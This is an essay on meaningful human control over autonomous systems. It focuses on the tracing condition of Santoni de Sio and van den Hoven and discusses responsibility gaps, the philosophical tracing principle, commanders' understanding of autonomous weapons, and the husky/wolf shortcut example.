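# Traceability as a Requirement for Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems

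## Human control and the gap in responsibility

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Meaningful human control is control over such a system that leaves people rightly responsible for what it does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out an influential philosophical account of that control, which includes the tracing condition. This condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The account grew out of a dispute about weapons, and researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars, surgical robots and medical diagnosis.

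### The origin of the phrase

In 2011 a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note on unmanned aircraft described an aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that letting such an aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" further, and would be lawful if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Meanwhile, ministers were telling Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control.

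*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign organisation Article 36, compared these statements and found the pledge too vague. A person sets some mission parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon, so requiring only "human control" excludes very little. Article 36 called for *meaningful* human control over each attack and listed some minimum requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason the system has proposed a particular object as a target, and the effects the weapon will have in that area. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

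The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported that Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war". At a UN meeting of experts in May 2014, many states welcomed the idea as a basis for discussion, though others thought it needed more work, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reported that states agreed in November 2026 to two more years of talks, without opening negotiations on binding rules.

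### Why a person in the loop may lack control

An older vocabulary classifies people by their relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the system waits for their decision, and on the loop if it acts by itself while they supervise. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) gave the standard example of why this vocabulary is too coarse. Someone sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. This person is fully in the loop but has no real control.

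A person can rely on a machine for information and still be in control. Horowitz and Scharre count a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range as in control, even though the pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers. The pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the target and the situation, and judges whether this attack is lawful and appropriate. The person under the light bulb lacks that knowledge and makes no such judgement. Roff and Moyes (2016) make the same point in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, where one of the two premises behind the idea of meaningful human control is that pressing "fire" on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. The other premise is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force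 with no human control at all.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that control can also fail in less obvious ways. A person may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the parts that matter most morally, or may have plenty of causal power but misjudge what the machine can do. Putting a human in the loop can then make matters worse, because the operator nearest the system takes the blame for failures that the wider organisation produced. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis management technologies, uses the established term "moral crumple zone" for this.

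A recent strike shows how human control can weaken without disappearing. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cites a New York Times investigation which found that operators directed the drone towards the station and software then picked the specific target, apparently propane tanks. Operators who send an armed drone to a petrol station bear responsibility for what follows, but on this account no person chose the object that the drone hit.

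### How the responsibility gap arises

A responsibility gap arises when an autonomous system causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible for it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), the classic statement of the problem, starts from the principle that we may justly hold people responsible only if they had control. Control here means knowing the particular facts surrounding one's action and being able to choose freely among alternatives in light of them.

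Ordinary machines fit this principle because they come with operating manuals. By specifying what the device will do, the manufacturer hands control of it to the operator. Matthias notes that even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns their house down with a candle that works as candles normally do is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

Learning machines upset this division. Suppose a vehicle on Mars stores pictures of the terrain it has crossed and estimates of how hard each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. It then falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle chose its route using data it collected after landing. Similarly, an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower might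 one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Its manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, yet be unable to predict or prevent this wait.

Matthias describes how engineers lose knowledge and control with successive programming techniques. They can read and correct the rules in an expert system. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which engineers cannot interpret directly, so they must probe the network with test cases. If the system keeps learning in service, its behaviour may change after the tests, and some errors become unavoidable because it learns by trial and error. Supervision does not always help. A machine may work too fast for a human to supervise, or may have been built because no expert is available, like a program that diagnoses lung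 cancer in remote rural areas. A responsibility gap arises when nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to assume responsibility for them.

Harm for which nobody is at fault is not new. Matthias gives the example of a remotely steered Mars vehicle lost in a sandstorm, where society bears the loss. He worries that such cases will multiply because we are unwilling to give up the machines that produce them. His argument has a weakness, which he mentions only in a footnote: the elevator's maker might be responsible for *selling* it without a proper warning of its dangers. Matthias calls this "a different point", but it may be the more important one, because a manufacturer who cannot foresee a particular error may still know that errors of that kind will occur.

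Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war and drew a harsher conclusion. In his example, an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine acted for reasons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction or a garbled order. A human who did this would be charged with war crimes, so who should be tried here: the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine?

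Sparrow holds that an autonomous agent's actions originate in it and reflect its own ends, and that to that extent nobody else is responsible for them. The more autonomous a weapon is, the weaker the case for holding responsible the people who built or deployed it. As *Punishing Robots* summarizes the dilemma, it would be unfair to hold the humans responsible and impossible to hold the machine responsible. Yet a just war requires that someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Sparrow argues that we owe our enemies at least that much respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical. Requiring a human to approve each strike would only postpone the problem, since the military pressures that favour autonomous weapons also favour letting them decide whether to fire.

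Matthias's argument requires only a machine whose behaviour its makers and users cannot predict. Sparrow's argument is strongest for a machine with something like ends of its own, and he leaves open how far any existing or future weapon has them. Philosophers still dispute whether either argument establishes a real gap in responsibility, but both arguments require any theory of control to identify a person whom we can fairly hold responsible.

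### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to meet that demand without requiring a human decision at every step. They drew on a theory of "guidance control", according to which people are responsible for an act if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. They reasoned that if an autonomous system counts as part of the process through which people act, similar conditions should apply to the people and the system together. They proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

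The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. This response must be robust, meaning that the behaviour would differ accordingly if the reasons or facts were different. An image classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies by the snow in the background fails this condition even when its answers are right, because it would misclassify a husky in the snow. The relevant people may be designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than operators, and deciding whose reasons count is itself a moral question.

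Tracing concerns the people at the other end of the relation. Moral philosophers already trace a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash back to the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person at two times to many people with a machine among them. In their definition, the system's actions must be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of one or more people who design or interact with it. They then spell out what this means. In the system's design history or context of use there must be at least one human agent who meets two requirements:

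- **The understanding requirement.** The person "understands or is in the position to understand" the system's capabilities and the possible effects of its use.
- **The moral awareness requirement.** The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that their own role and the system's effects may give other people grounds for "legitimate moral reactions toward them".

The abstract of the same paper is weaker, requiring only that the design ensure an outcome can always be traced to "at least one human" among those who designed or operated the system. On this wording, it does not matter what that person knew. The operator under the light bulb would satisfy the requirement, and so might anyone whose name appears in a launch log. The body of the paper requires that the outcome be traceable to someone's understanding, which the light-bulb operator lacks. A later passage specifies that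 one person must have both technical and moral understanding "at the same time".

Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the system's capabilities and accepts moral responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that commanders will take the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that tracing fails here and that there is a responsibility gap, even though many people contributed to the outcome. The conditions are meant to secure human control, but people can use that control badly. For example, if a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, the attack is under meaningful human control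 and the commander is culpable for it.

The definition is less clear about how much a person must actually understand. Being "in the position to understand" seems to require only the opportunity, so a commander who could have studied the weapon but did not might qualify. Elsewhere in the paper, however, a system may fall outside meaningful human control because commanders who lack training or experience do not perceive its actions as their own. The two passages are consistent if an untrained commander is not yet in a position to understand, but then whether a commander meets the definition depends heavily on how much training is enough.

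Both versions of the condition are still in use. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving study, requires only that responsibility for the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one human. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) requires a human who understands the system's capabilities and is suitably placed to bear moral responsibility. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* would accept an institution in place of a person, which departs from the 2018 definition. The stronger wording is worth defending because the weaker one can be met by someone who merely presses a button, whom the word "meaningful" was supposed to exclude. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) similarly argues that, in the case of the Uber test car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, arbitrarily designating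 the safety driver or a software engineer as responsible would not achieve tracing. The responsible person needs training for the role, and the system must make it technically feasible to act on the responsibility.

### Responsible in what sense, and for what purpose

"Responsible" has at least three senses, which Kozlovski distinguishes using the case of Herbert, a personnel executive who has the final say on hiring. Herbert turns down an applicant called April. She complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel finds him responsible for discrimination. The panel may mean that Herbert is open to blame and sanctions because he knew what he was doing and had control over it (accountability). It may mean that he must explain or justify the decision (answerability). Or it may mean that the decision expresses his values and shows what sort of person he is (attributability).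 Someone can be responsible in one sense but not another. Herbert might owe an explanation, for example, but turn out to deserve no blame once he has given it.

The moral awareness requirement fits accountability best, because it refers to legitimate moral reactions. The grieving relatives Sparrow describes want answerability as well, because they want to know the reasons for a death. Attributability has the least support in the definition. It is suggested only by a remark just after the definition, where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write of some person's "understanding and endorsing" what the system does.

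For the two philosophers, tracing begins before any damage is done. They want people along the chain who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent bad outcomes. In later work, Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci called the corresponding failure the active responsibility gap, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes as a situation where no one is positioned to prevent harm. The two requirements plausibly work together here, because someone who knows how a system can go wrong and expects to face others' reactions if it does has both the knowledge and the motive to check it before switching it on.

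This kind of prevention requires designers not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult for users. It also requires evidence about people. For a car with assisted cruise control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want psychological and social data on whether drivers are able and motivated in practice to do their part when needed. If they are not, they may need new training and licensing, which a rule about who pays after a crash does not provide.

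## Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice

The tracing condition is named after the tracing principle in moral philosophy, which holds that a person can be responsible for an act they did not control because of an earlier choice that they did control. Philosophers developed the principle for a single person whose abilities change between the choice and the act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to all the people who build and use a machine, so how well it supports their view depends on how much of the original reasoning still holds when many people are involved.

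### The drunk driver

Most theories of moral responsibility impose two conditions. The control condition excuses a kleptomaniac who steals out of an irresistible desire. The epistemic (or knowledge) condition excuses a man who spoils a surprise party because nobody told him it was a surprise. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) give both examples in *The Truth about Tracing*, then add a guest called Dan, who gets drunk at the party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too poor to avoid it. Dan would have an excuse if the control condition had to hold at the moment of the collision, but they argue that he has none because he controlled whether he got drunk, and everyone knows or should know what alcohol does to driving.

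John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had already stated the principle in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), using the similar case of Max, a driver who kills a child at a crossing. Agule (2016) sets out their version in *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song*. Under this version, if a person acts at T1 while able to respond to reasons, and can reasonably be expected to know that this will or may lead them to act without that ability at a later time, T2, they are responsible for what they do at T2.

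The principle requires both control and knowledge at T1. In the film *North by Northwest*, Roger Thornhill drives drunk after his enemies force bourbon on him, and he is not responsible because he never chose to drink. Agule describes a Minnesota case that depended on knowledge, in which a hit-and-run driver blamed his prescribed medicine. The state's supreme court ruled that the medicine could excuse him if it had made him temporarily insane and he had no good reason to know that it would.

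Few real drunk drivers are like Max. Agule notes, following the legal philosopher Douglas Husak, that alcohol often impairs people's capacity to reason but rarely destroys it, so the typical drunk driver is partly responsible even without tracing. Someone who launches an autonomous system may be closer to Max, since they may have no control over what the machine does next.

### Guidance control and ownership

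At T2, Max lacks guidance control, which Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires. To have guidance control, a person must act from a process that is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza call this process the act's mechanism.

A mechanism is moderately responsive if it can recognise strong reasons and act on them in a broad enough range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic man who sees that somebody in the street needs help. He accepts that he ought to go out, but his phobia makes this extremely difficult, so the mechanism does not respond well enough to a reason he recognises.

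The ownership condition deals with brainwashing and similar kinds of manipulation, where a mechanism may respond to reasons perfectly well but the person has grounds for not regarding it as theirs. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, which involves three steps:

1. The person sees that her decisions have effects in the world.
2. She sees that others may have moral reactions toward her because of those effects.
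3. She bases both of these views on her evidence in an appropriate way.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the procedure is random and has decided to rely on it anyway, so she must accept that others will hold her accountable for the result.

In the original theory, ownership is a condition on the mechanism a person acts from, whereas tracing deals with people who have no suitable mechanism when they act. Agule therefore sets ownership aside as irrelevant to whether we need tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine the two by recasting the ownership condition as a tracing condition. They model it on the drunk driver, but take its two requirements from the first two steps of taking responsibility. A defender of this condition therefore has to answer objections to tracing as well as doubts about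 whether anyone can "own" a machine the way they own their mind.

### Jeff the Jerk

In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argues that many cases that seem well suited to tracing fail the knowledge condition. In these cases, we want to hold someone responsible, so we look for an earlier moment when they had control, but at that moment they could not reasonably have foreseen what would happen.

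In his best-known example, which Fischer and Tognazzini reproduce at length, a middle manager called Jeff has to tell long-time employees that they are losing their jobs. He does it rudely and inconsiderately, because he is a jerk and no longer notices. He became one on purpose. At 15 he decided that only jerks had success with girls, worried about whether his friends would laugh at him, and then trained himself to behave like one. Within a school year he was no longer pretending.

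Vargas expects three reactions to this story: that Jeff is responsible for how he treated the employees, that his character was so fixed that he lacked control when he did it, and that at 15 he could not reasonably have foreseen that he would one day lay people off in this way. If all three are right, Jeff is responsible, but we cannot trace his responsibility to any moment. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine the knowledge condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

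Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff really lacks control, since we normally assume that even a confirmed jerk can act against his character. Their main reply grants that he lacks it and asks what he needed to foresee. They describe the outcome in three ways. In the narrowest description, Jeff fires those particular employees on that day in that manner. In a broader one, he fires some employees somewhere in a despicable way. In the broadest, he treats some people poorly at some point because of his jerky character. No 15-year-old could foresee the first, and expecting him to foresee the second would probably be asking too much. But a boy who sets out to become a jerk can foresee that he will treat people badly, and Fischer and Tognazzini argue that this is enough. Similarly, people who get drunk are accountable for what they then do, even if they didn't know beforehand what it would be.

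This reply is convincing in Jeff's case, but it makes responsibility depend on how broadly we describe the outcome. Almost anyone can foresee that they will offend somebody some day. In a footnote, Fischer and Tognazzini accept that we may therefore be responsible for offending people inadvertently, but say we may not be *blameworthy* for it, and they leave open what blameworthiness requires. This distinction matters for autonomous systems because a manufacturer can nearly always foresee that its product will make some mistake. Such general foresight may make the manufacturer responsible in their sense without showing that anyone deserves blame.

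Tracing also depends on how likely the outcome was when the person made the earlier choice. Another of Vargas's characters, Ruben, comes home after a few beers at a football game, throws his four-year-old niece into the air as he always does, and fails to catch her. Fischer and Tognazzini trace his responsibility to the throw, because he could have foreseen that he *might* drop her. They admit that a bare possibility would not be enough, but do not say what would. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, proposes that the required likelihood should fall as the possible harm becomes more serious. He imagines two jugglers in a busy train station who are equally skilled and so equally likely to drop something. One juggles expensive watches borrowed from passers-by and the other juggles glass vials of mustard gas, so the second should pay far more attention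 to the risk. Timpe also holds that ignorance is no excuse when the person is to blame for it, and he requires only reasonable belief about what might happen. On his view, people who deploy a weapon have to consider much less likely failures than people who install an elevator.

Some outcomes are hard to foresee even in general terms. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, agrees that Fischer and Tognazzini may have dealt with Jeff's case, but thinks this is only because Jeff decided to become a certain kind of person. His own example is Greg, who draws up a list of layoffs for a company of 1,200 and includes six jobs that even his superiors are at first reluctant to cut. Greg has lost the ability to treat the interests of his social inferiors as reasons, but he never chose to become this way. At a new school he drifted into copying his obnoxious classmates, and although he outgrew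 the manner, he kept dividing the world into big shots and nobodies. Shabo goes through twelve points in Greg's life and finds none at which Greg should have seen where he was heading. He still considers Greg blameworthy, because Greg repeatedly ignored reasons to pay more attention to other people's feelings, which made him less able to notice later warnings.

Shabo tentatively suggests a compromise. When an outcome depends on a pivotal moment, such as deciding to drink without a plan for getting home, the person is blameworthy only if they could have foreseen the outcome. When someone's character forms gradually, without such a moment, they can be blameworthy for the cumulative result even if they could not have foreseen it.

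### Whether the earlier choice is enough

Other critics think we can explain the drunk driver's responsibility without a tracing principle. According to Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* (2016), Matt King argues that recklessness or negligence fully explains it. Someone who drinks to the point of incapacity creates an unjustified risk. They are reckless if they know this and negligent if they only should have known it, and we already hold people responsible for both kinds of conduct and their foreseeable consequences. Andrew Khoury goes further and, according to Shabo, holds that consequences matter to blame only as evidence of the quality of a person's will, so the driver is equally blameworthy whether or not he hits anyone.

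Agule illustrates the difference between the two views with the case of Max, who drinks, then drives, then kills a child. Without tracing, Max is responsible for drinking as an action, and for the driving and the death as consequences of it. With tracing, he is also responsible for the driving *as an action*, although he was incapable of responding to reasons when he did it. Agule thinks this addition matters because a wrongful action, unlike a bad consequence, can make an otherwise blameless person blameworthy. For example, a surgeon who competently performs a risky but warranted operation is not to blame if the patient dies, though she may deeply regret the death.

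He then argues that the addition gives the wrong answer in some cases. He uses the name Odysseus for anyone who gives up control for good reason, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast to hear the Sirens safely. One such person is a patient who insults the nurses while coming round from a powerful anaesthetic after an operation she desperately needed. She agreed to the anaesthetic while fully competent and could foresee that it might affect her in this way. The tracing principle therefore makes her responsible for the insults as an action, and so blameworthy, but Agule thinks she is merely unlucky. Defenders of tracing could limit the principle to people who were at fault for losing control, but he argues that it would then add nothing to King's view.

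Shabo partly answers Khoury by objecting to his definition of a consequence. Khoury defines a consequence as an event described without reference to the agent's mental states, which leaves out the drunk driver's impaired *decision* to drive, and that decision is part of what we blame him for. But this objection affects only Khoury's version of the view, and Agule's example of the patient remains a serious problem for anyone who thinks that tracing has a distinctive role in explaining responsibility.

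The dispute matters for machines because people often hand over control for good reasons, such as a computer's faster reactions. If the critics are right, people are responsible for the decision to hand over control, and what the machine then does is a consequence of that decision. We can still hold someone responsible if the decision was bad, but if it was justified, we may find only people who owe an explanation or repair. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want more than this, since they treat the machine as part of the process through which people act.

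### From one person to many

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven bring machines under the tracing principle by appealing to the view in cognitive science and philosophy that the human mind is "extended", so that decisions do not depend on the brain alone. They argue that if we consider an autonomous system part of the mechanism through which people act, the conditions for guidance control can apply to it. They do not argue that any particular weapon or car meets the standard for being part of someone's mind. The extended mind view also does not settle whose mechanism the machine belongs to when one person designed it and another is using it.

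One argument for tracing responsibility to more people draws on cases where it already leads from one person to another. If someone has tampered with a driver's brakes, the driver is not responsible for the crash. In an example from Bernard Williams, a captain tells a man to choose one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces the responsibility to the captain, who created the dilemma. The argument then extends to a pilot who relies on a collision avoidance system. Responsibility for a failure may trace back to the pilot for neglecting an earlier check or, if the pilot was not at fault, to the designers.

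These examples support a weaker conclusion than the drunk driver example does. Dan is the same man sober and drunk, so it seems natural to hold him responsible for the driving itself. A saboteur who cuts a driver's brakes is responsible for cutting them and for what foreseeably followed, but not for the driving. When tracing is applied between different people, it therefore looks much like its critics' view that each person is responsible for their own choices and the foreseeable consequences.

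The extension may still work despite this. Sebo (2015), in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, argues that we could be responsible for our past actions even if we were not the same agents over time. We could, for instance, be complicit in them or liable for them, much as we can be for what other people do. If this is right, it matters less than it seems that Dan is one man, and the step from one person to many is smaller. But complicity and liability require some particular connection to what was done, so in the case of machines we still have to explain what connects a designer or an operator to the harm.

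Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use duties to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. Users should check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make such checks possible. A person who neglects such a duty is at fault for that neglect, no matter who operates the system later. The argument is sound, but it does not cover harms that occur even though everyone did their duty.

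*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) instead traces responsibility through delegation. In one example, a care home uses robots to help residents stand up. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination causes the robot to wrench his shoulders and wrists. Arguably nobody was negligent in failing to foresee this. Porter holds that the harm is still attributable to the people who took part in the decision to delegate the task, meaning that it gives a basis for judging them morally. They include the person who delegates on the spot and those who designed, constrained and approved the robot for that purpose. They are also *blameworthy* if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their risk assessment, or if the purpose did not justify the risk.

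Delegation explains better than the extended mind does why several people can be connected to one act by a machine. It also separates the connection from blame, which deals with cases like Agule's patient. But Porter treats delegation as an exception to the usual conditions of control and knowledge, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that someone understand the system. Delegation also fits some people better than others, since a care home manager who puts a robot to work has plainly delegated something, but an engineer who wrote part of its software may not have.

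The extension also leaves out the control that Dan has in the drunk driver case. When he chose to drink, he had control and could foresee the danger. The two requirements of the tracing condition concern only what a person understands or could understand, not whether the person made a free choice that affected the outcome. A junior programmer might understand exactly what a system can do, and know that others may blame her for it, but have no power to stop its release. She could still satisfy the condition as written. The two philosophers clearly want more, because they say that tracing requires people who can take active steps to prevent bad outcomes, but this requirement belongs in the definition.

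Systems that a large team builds through many small decisions raise a further difficulty, because their history may resemble Greg's more than Dan's. Shabo can blame Greg because he ignored one warning after another. If six engineers each overlook one small warning, none of them has repeatedly ignored warnings as Greg did, and it is unclear why their blame should add up. Requiring one person to understand the whole system is a sensible precaution. That person would have the overview Greg lacked, but this does not by itself show that they are to blame for what the others did.

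### From owning a mind to understanding a device

The other half of the extension replaces ownership of one's mind with understanding of a machine. Fischer and Ravizza's first step is seeing that one's decisions affect the world, which becomes the understanding requirement. Their second is seeing that others may react morally to those effects, which becomes the moral awareness requirement.

The first of these changes is larger than it looks. In the original, people come to see themselves as the source of certain effects, whereas understanding a device is knowledge about something else and does not make the device one's own. An engineer at a rival company might understand a weapon better than anyone who uses it. The definition excludes her because it requires the person to be involved in the system's design or use. The moral awareness requirement adds that the person must be able to see how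 their role may expose them to others' reactions. Ownership therefore depends mostly on a person's role and their awareness of it, and less on technical understanding.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend the change by comparing a system that nobody properly understands and endorses to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to *someone's* reasons but not to their own. In the original theory, which concerns people, the ownership condition protects the person who acts, by excusing someone whom others have manipulated. When the condition is applied to machines, one person anywhere in the chain can satisfy it. Suppose a company designs a driving system that leads its users to trust it too much, and its chief designer knows this and knows that she may be blamed. The system's behaviour is traceable to her, so the condition is met, although the driver is in much the same position as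 the manipulated person in the original theory. This seems the right result if we want to find someone responsible, but it does not show that the driver has any control.

The new definition omits Fischer and Ravizza's third step, that a person's views must rest appropriately on evidence. Perhaps the word "understands" implies it, since a person with a false picture of a system does not understand it. But the definition also accepts someone who is only "in the position to understand", and such a person may not have formed any view. On the original theory, they would not yet have taken responsibility for anything. The woman who tosses a coin has taken responsibility, because she knows what sort of procedure she is relying on, even though she cannot predict the result. A driver who trusts a car because of its advertising has only had the opportunity to learn what sort of system the car is.

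## Understanding what a system can do and cause

The understanding requirement covers both a system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it. A weapon that recognises tanks can do so wherever it is used, but firing at a tank in a desert has very different effects from firing at one beside a market. The definition does not mention limits, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven must mean to include them, since the commanders in their example of a responsibility gap go wrong by overestimating a weapon. A person therefore has to know what the system can and cannot do, and the likely effects of using it in a particular place.

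### Six matters for a commander

To show how demanding this is, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a list from Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general must consider:

1. its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be in the area;
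2. whether it can comply with the laws of war in this particular battlespace;
3. whether the mission or the expected conditions call for closer human supervision;
4. whether she or her staff could switch it off at once if they had to;
5. how robust its software is, especially against an enemy who tries to tamper with it or take it over;
6. how well its operators or monitors know the technology, the operation and the laws of war.

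Knowledge about the weapon is only part of understanding what it can do and cause. A manual can give its range and explosive power, but whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war also depends on where it is used. In a town where some residents have taken up arms, it would have to distinguish ordinary civilians from those who appear to have joined the fighting. A commander who knows that the weapon recognises uniforms would have to work out that recognising uniforms is not enough there.

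Whether a commander can switch the weapon off depends on her staff, their communications and how much time they have. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, cites Christof Heyns's warning that robots often make decisions in nanoseconds, so a supervisor may have little power to override them. Saxon adds that some cyber weapons may have no off switch once released onto the internet. The risk of tampering is even harder to judge. A good test record is weak evidence that the weapon will resist it, because an enemy will look for exactly the conditions in which the software fails.

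No commander can find all this out alone. She has to rely on engineers' test reports and on what her officers tell her about the operators, so a large part of her understanding is knowing which reports to trust and what they leave out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently assess everything on the list, and point out that official procedures requiring commanders to do so do not make them able to.

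Saxon concludes that ignorance of a system's capabilities does not free a commander from legal accountability, so commanders will need a sound understanding of these weapons before they can lead units that use them. Saxon also quotes Sir Brian Burridge, who commanded British forces in Iraq, as saying that this is nothing new, since commanders have always been accountable for the weapons they deploy and do not take reliability on trust. The duty is old, but it is harder to fulfil when a weapon's behaviour depends on what it has learned from examples, because even its makers may not know what it has learned.

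### The husky and the wolf

Kozlovski asks whether a person needs expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only needs to know how it typically behaves. An experiment with pictures of animals suggests that the necessary level of understanding lies between the two.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a program to tell wolves from huskies. They chose its 20 training pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the program labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers made the program bad on purpose, to see whether people would notice, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell this as if the flaw were unintended.

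A hypothetical example shows how much a person can miss. Suppose a collection contains pictures of 500 wolves, 480 of them in snow, and 500 huskies, 20 of them in snow. A program that only detects snow, and labels any animal in snow a wolf, gets 480 wolves and 480 huskies right, so it scores 96%. A village that keeps sled dogs then buys the program. If 400 of 500 huskies there stand in snow and the wolf pictures are unchanged, the score falls to 58%.

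| Invented example | Wolves in snow | Huskies in snow | Huskies called wolves | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 480 of 500 | 20 of 500 | 20 | 96% |
| Sled-dog village | 480 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 400 | 58% |

With equal numbers of each animal, the program's score is (w + 1 − h) / 2, where w is the share of wolves in snow and h is the share of huskies in snow. The score depends entirely on the surroundings. If snow were equally common behind both animals, the program would do no better than chance.

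A buyer who knows only the program's score would expect it to misjudge about 20 of the village's huskies, when it will in fact misjudge 400. Knowing that the program relies on snow would let the buyer foresee the problem before anyone switches it on, even without knowing how the program stores what it has learned. Expert knowledge of the inner workings might not help. In a deep neural network, many nodes together represent one feature and each node helps to represent many features, so someone could read every number in the network without discovering that it relies on snow. The buyer needs to know which features of the world the program responds to, and where those features stop reliably indicating which animal is present.

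Real scores can mislead in the same way. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues compared two programs that sort texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. They trained the first on raw newsgroup posts, in which header lines and authors' names often revealed the category, and the second on posts with many of these clues removed. On further posts from the same newsgroups, the first program scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%. But on web pages about the same subjects, the first scored only 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so anyone choosing by the original test would have picked the worse program. People with basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better one once they saw which words each program relied on.

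Researchers call misleading cues of this kind shortcuts. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of a network that classifies medical images as cancer or non-cancer using non-medical information left in the image by mistake. Ratti thinks scientists struggle to anticipate shortcuts because what a network relies on often doesn't match any human concept. Snow is an easy case because we have a word for it and can see it in the picture. When nobody can name the cue, people have to learn where the system fails in some other way, such as by testing it where they plan to use it.

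### Knowledge and skill

A person can know many facts about a system without being able to handle it. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, therefore include both theoretical knowledge and practical skill in the requirement. On their view, meaningful control increases with each, and designers should fit the system to its users' abilities. This makes understanding a matter of degree, which is not stated in the 2018 definition. It also adds abilities that "understand" would not normally cover, such as taking the wheel in time.

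Knowledge of how a system behaves and the skill to take over from it often belong to different people. An engineer may know exactly when a car's software stops detecting the road markings but be slow to take over, while a driver may take over smoothly without being able to explain why the car drifted. The engineer's knowledge helps in that moment only if it has already reached the driver through a warning or training.

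Skill gained from experience has the same weakness as the snow program. Someone who had used the program for years on the original kind of picture would have seen it succeed 24 times out of 25 and would have good reason to trust it. But this trust would be based on the same unrepresentative pictures that led to the program's mistake, so it would be misplaced in the village. Drivers who have learned on dry motorways what their car can handle may be in a similar position when they first drive it in heavy rain.

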